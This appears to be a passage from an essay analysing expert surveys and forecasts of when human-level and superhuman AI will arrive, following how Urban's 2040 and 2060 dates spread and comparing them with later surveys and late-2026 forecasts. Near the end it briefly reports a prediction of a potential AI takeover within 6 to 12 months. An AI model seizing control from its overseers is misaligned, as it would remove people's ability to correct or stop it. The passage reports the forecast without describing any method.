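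Etzioni's survey doesn't contradict 2060 either, but it offers that date little support. Six of the 80 Fellows who responded expected superintelligence by 2041. For half of the 80 to expect it by 2060, another 34 would have to, or 63% of those who ticked "more than 25 years". That answer covered 2050 and 2500 alike. The question also didn't specify a probability, so a Fellow could answer with the year superintelligence became likely or the year it became nearly certain. Walsh found the results similar to Müller and Bostrom's if you read the question the second way and compare the answers with their 90% year for HLMI, but he thought the wording too ambiguous to support many conclusions.

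The 25% who answered "never" are harder to reconcile with Urban's account. In the earlier survey, only 16.5% answered "never" even when asked for the year by which the probability would reach 90%. The difference may be partly because Etzioni asked about outdoing the best human brains in wisdom and social skills, which is much harder than doing most jobs as well as a typical person. But his target was closer to what Urban meant by superintelligence than anything Müller and Bostrom asked about.

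### Bostrom's own reservation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns that the survey's samples were small and "not necessarily representative of the general expert population". He also says that the medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". He considers a 10% chance of HLMI not existing by 2075, or even by 2100, too low.

This objection is to the 90% year, so someone who shares it could still give HLMI an even chance by 2040. Bostrom doesn't give a 50% year of his own in that passage, but he does cite the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, whose 10%, 50% and 90% years were 2030, 2050 and 2100. Bostrom considers Nilsson's view quite representative of many experts in the area. Nilsson's 50% year is the same as the TOP100 group's, and his 90% year is 30 years later than theirs.

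Bostrom also gave a higher probability than the respondents did to superintelligence arriving soon after HLMI. This would make Urban's 2060 earlier, while Bostrom's expectation of later HLMI would make it later, and his book doesn't contain the numbers needed to tell which effect is larger. Muehlhauser was more explicit about HLMI in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published the month before Urban's essay, where he wrote that he and Bostrom both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to.

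## How the dates spread and how they compare with later forecasts

By the day Urban published the second part of his essay, readers had shared the first part 22,000 times on social media. That June, Guan (2015) recommended the series as a "perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, a short post for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, has recorded the first part of Urban's essay for a podcast of its course readings.

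The survey results also reached the business world through the essay. *Future of Work, Think Series*, a presentation from the advertising company Ogilvy, reproduces Urban's passage on the survey and credits Wait But Why. It repeats his mistaken claims that the survey covered "hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences" and that "over half" of them were almost certain of AGI within a teenager's lifetime. It also keeps his remark that AGI is more likely than not "25 years from now", which was correct in 2015. Anyone who counts from 2026 gets 2051, although the passage itself lists 2040.

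These copies spread the figure to more people but added no new evidence for it. Someone who came across 2040 in the essay, on the podcast and in a company presentation would have encountered the same survey result three times.

The 2060 date doesn't seem to have spread as far. BlueDot's recording of part of the essay includes the 2040 median but not the later date, and the passage in Ogilvy's presentation ends before Urban calculates 2060. In an online comment on the essay, one early reader asked how much people trusted expert polls that put general AI about 30 years away and superintelligence about 60. The reader may have misremembered 2060 as 60 years. They also attributed a date for superintelligence to the experts, as Urban does towards the end of his essay.

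### Retellings of the survey itself

Others took their figures directly from Müller and Bostrom. Muehlhauser did so a month before the essay, in his article for the World Economic Forum. He used only the TOP100 group and gave no year, writing that AI scientists strongly expected HLMI this century but found it very hard to say when. He put superintelligence "within the next few decades" after HLMI. His summary is vaguer than Urban's but closer to what the respondents had said.

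Bostrom himself presented the survey to a general audience in a 2015 TED talk. In the transcript, Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he gives the median 50% year for human-level machine intelligence as "2040 or 2050", depending on the group of experts. He adds that it could happen much later or sooner and that "nobody really knows". His dates are a fair summary of the four group medians, but he changed the definition. In the talk, human-level AI can do "almost any job at least as well as an adult human", whereas the survey asked about most professions. He also called the respondents "some of the world's leading A.I. experts", which fits the TOP100 group much better than the other 141 responses.

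Two months after the Future of Life Institute's readers could have heard "nobody really knows" from Bostrom, the caveat had gone.

Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, a post on the institute's website, introduced the talk by writing that Bostrom "posits we will hit ASI by 2040 or 2050". Bostrom gave those years as the dates by which human-level AI had an even chance of existing. Haas presented them as Bostrom's forecast for superintelligence, though Bostrom expected even human-level AI later than most AI scientists did.

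Copying errors can matter too. The AI Impacts table that repeats the pooled years in the TOP100 row would mislead anyone who used it to test Walsh's criticism. Such a reader would find that the most-cited authors had also answered 2040, and would conclude that the mix of respondents made no difference. (The same table puts the PT-AI group's response rate at 43%. That is the number of people who responded, and the rate was 49%.)

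Müller and Bostrom's chapter appeared on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025, more than 12 years after most respondents answered. Its abstract refers to the probability that "the best experts currently assign" to HLMI. A reader who noticed only the posting date could take "currently" to mean 2025, although the abstract dates the questionnaire to 2012 and 2013.

### The larger surveys

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues put similar questions to a broader sample. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 responded. None were invited for their interest in general intelligence, which removes Walsh's main objection. The invitation also didn't mention the survey's topic, so strong views on it were less likely to affect who responded.

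*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* reports a combined forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. Grace and colleagues defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring machines to beat humans at every task, so a date later than 2040 is not surprising.

They asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor" instead, the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat humans at every task could also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet in the combined forecast, full automation reached a 50% chance only in 2138, 122 years after the survey.

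Changing the wording moved the date by 77 years, whereas Müller and Bostrom's pooled and TOP100 medians were only ten years apart. Respondents contradicted themselves in other ways too. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates put HLMI 30 years away but the automation of AI researchers' own jobs 109 years away, even though HLMI would have to be better than people at AI research as well. Many respondents probably had no settled date in mind and came up with one based on whatever the question made them think of. Müller and Bostrom used only one wording, so nobody knows how much a different one would have changed their 2040 median.

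A subtler difference in the questions also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some people to name the year for a given probability, as Müller and Bostrom had, and asked others to give the probability for a given year. By their regression, the first form produced waiting times about 29% shorter than the second. The 45-year figure averages the two forms, so a rough correction to match Müller and Bostrom's form gives 38 years, or 2054 instead of 2061.

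That is only four years after the TOP100 group's 2050, despite the stricter definition. Scott Alexander, comparing the surveys on his blog Slate Star Codex, also thought the gap between 2040 and the new dates was more likely due to the different samples than to the different definitions. He noted that Müller and Bostrom had included people from less mainstream branches of AI research and that the TOP100 group came closer to Grace's respondents. The comparison can't be exact, because 2040 and 2050 are medians of individual answers, while Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

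The 2016 respondents gave a median probability of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of HLMI, the same as Müller and Bostrom's pooled median for their own two-year question. So the mainstream sample was no more sceptical of a fast transition, but it expected the transition to start much later. The respondents' combined forecast gave slightly less than an even chance of HLMI by 2060, Urban's year for superintelligence.

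AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017. Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the results of both.

| Survey | Responses | HLMI, 10% year | HLMI, 50% year | All occupations, 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 (looser HLMI) | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | not asked |
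| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | – | 2060 | 2164 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

(The 2022 figure for HLMI was 2059 in the first report, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).)

The 50% year for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys and probably accounts for much of the change. The 2023 estimate from mainstream researchers was within seven years of the old pooled median of 2040, though for a much harder target. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz stresses that HLMI is hard to meet because it covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. With Müller and Bostrom's definition, the same researchers would presumably have given an earlier year, which might well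 have been close to 2040.

The two definitions are easy to confuse because both are called HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the 69-year difference between 2047 and 2116 but attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording, "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", to the earlier date. This makes the difference look more reasonable than it was, because automating every job is obviously harder than automating most of them. For the earlier date, the respondents had in fact considered machines that could do every task.

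Grace's team surveyed researchers again in 2024 and summed up the results in the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". One answer has already aged badly. The median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. (The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the doubters in Urban's essay, had called a 2025 forecast of such progress "pure fantasy".)

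Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a newer, three-year survey that asks what AI will have done by a fixed year, 2040. It repeatedly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events). The experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. The median expert thought AI would by then be comparable to a "technology of the century". That is a big claim, but AI could meet it without being able to do most jobs.

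### Forecasts in late 2026

Most critics of the 2040 date in 2015–17 thought it was too early. Muehlhauser preferred 2050, the AI researchers Walsh surveyed gave a median in the 2060s, and Bostrom wanted to put more probability on late dates. By late 2026, several prominent forecasters thought 2040 was much too late.

The most detailed of these forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though Lifland and colleagues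 call for one.

Neither target is HLMI. An AI could replace every AI researcher and still be unable to do most of the world's jobs, many of which are manual. The second target is in one way closer to the superintelligence in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, which had to surpass every human in most professions. But Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, so physical jobs could come later. Someone could therefore accept their forecast and still give 2040 as the 50% year for HLMI, though few would, since AI that outdid the best human engineers would probably speed up robotics too.

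The forecast depends heavily on one recent estimate. The evaluation group METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They then extrapolated several trends, most of which pointed to a Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

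Such a large surprise is a good reason to change a forecast, but also to distrust the model that produced the last one. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and the low end of that range would support a much smaller revision. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

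Others have moved in the same direction. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that experts say superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon, and a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, 30 years before Urban's date. Mowshowitz also devotes a section to the many sceptics.

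Walsh's objection to the AGI-conference group could also be made against these forecasters, and those who have just changed their minds are more likely to publish than those who haven't. The forecasters were not chosen at random from a list of researchers, so their forecasts don't replace a survey.

Their recent record is better evidence in their favour than their numbers. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but in August 2025 he predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

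The economy changed more slowly. Most forecasters, Todd included, had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. People had expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller miss than on the mathematics test. HLMI concerns what machines can do, not how widely employers use them, so slow adoption doesn't rule out an early date. But HLMI is defined by the professions a machine can carry out, and success at mathematics may be a poor guide to how soon a machine could do most of them.

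### What the passing of 2022 means

The survey's pooled 10% year, 2022, passed without HLMI. This neither refutes nor confirms the forecast, because anyone who gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by then thought it probably wouldn't, and so did people who considered it far less likely.

Suppose one forecaster gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2022 and another gave it 1%. HLMI did not exist by then, an outcome the first forecaster had considered 90% likely and the second 99% likely, so it favours the second forecaster by only 1.1 to 1. If HLMI had existed by then, that would have favoured the first by 10 to 1.

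The years without HLMI should still have changed the respondents' other dates. Suppose the imaginary respondent gave all three pooled medians for HLMI, with the chance again spread evenly between those years. Learning only that HLMI didn't exist by 2022 would move this respondent's 50% year from 2040 to about 2044. If HLMI still doesn't exist at the end of 2026, that year moves to about 2048. Waiting alone makes the date later, so forecasters who now give a year well before 2040 must be relying on what they have learned about AI since 2013.
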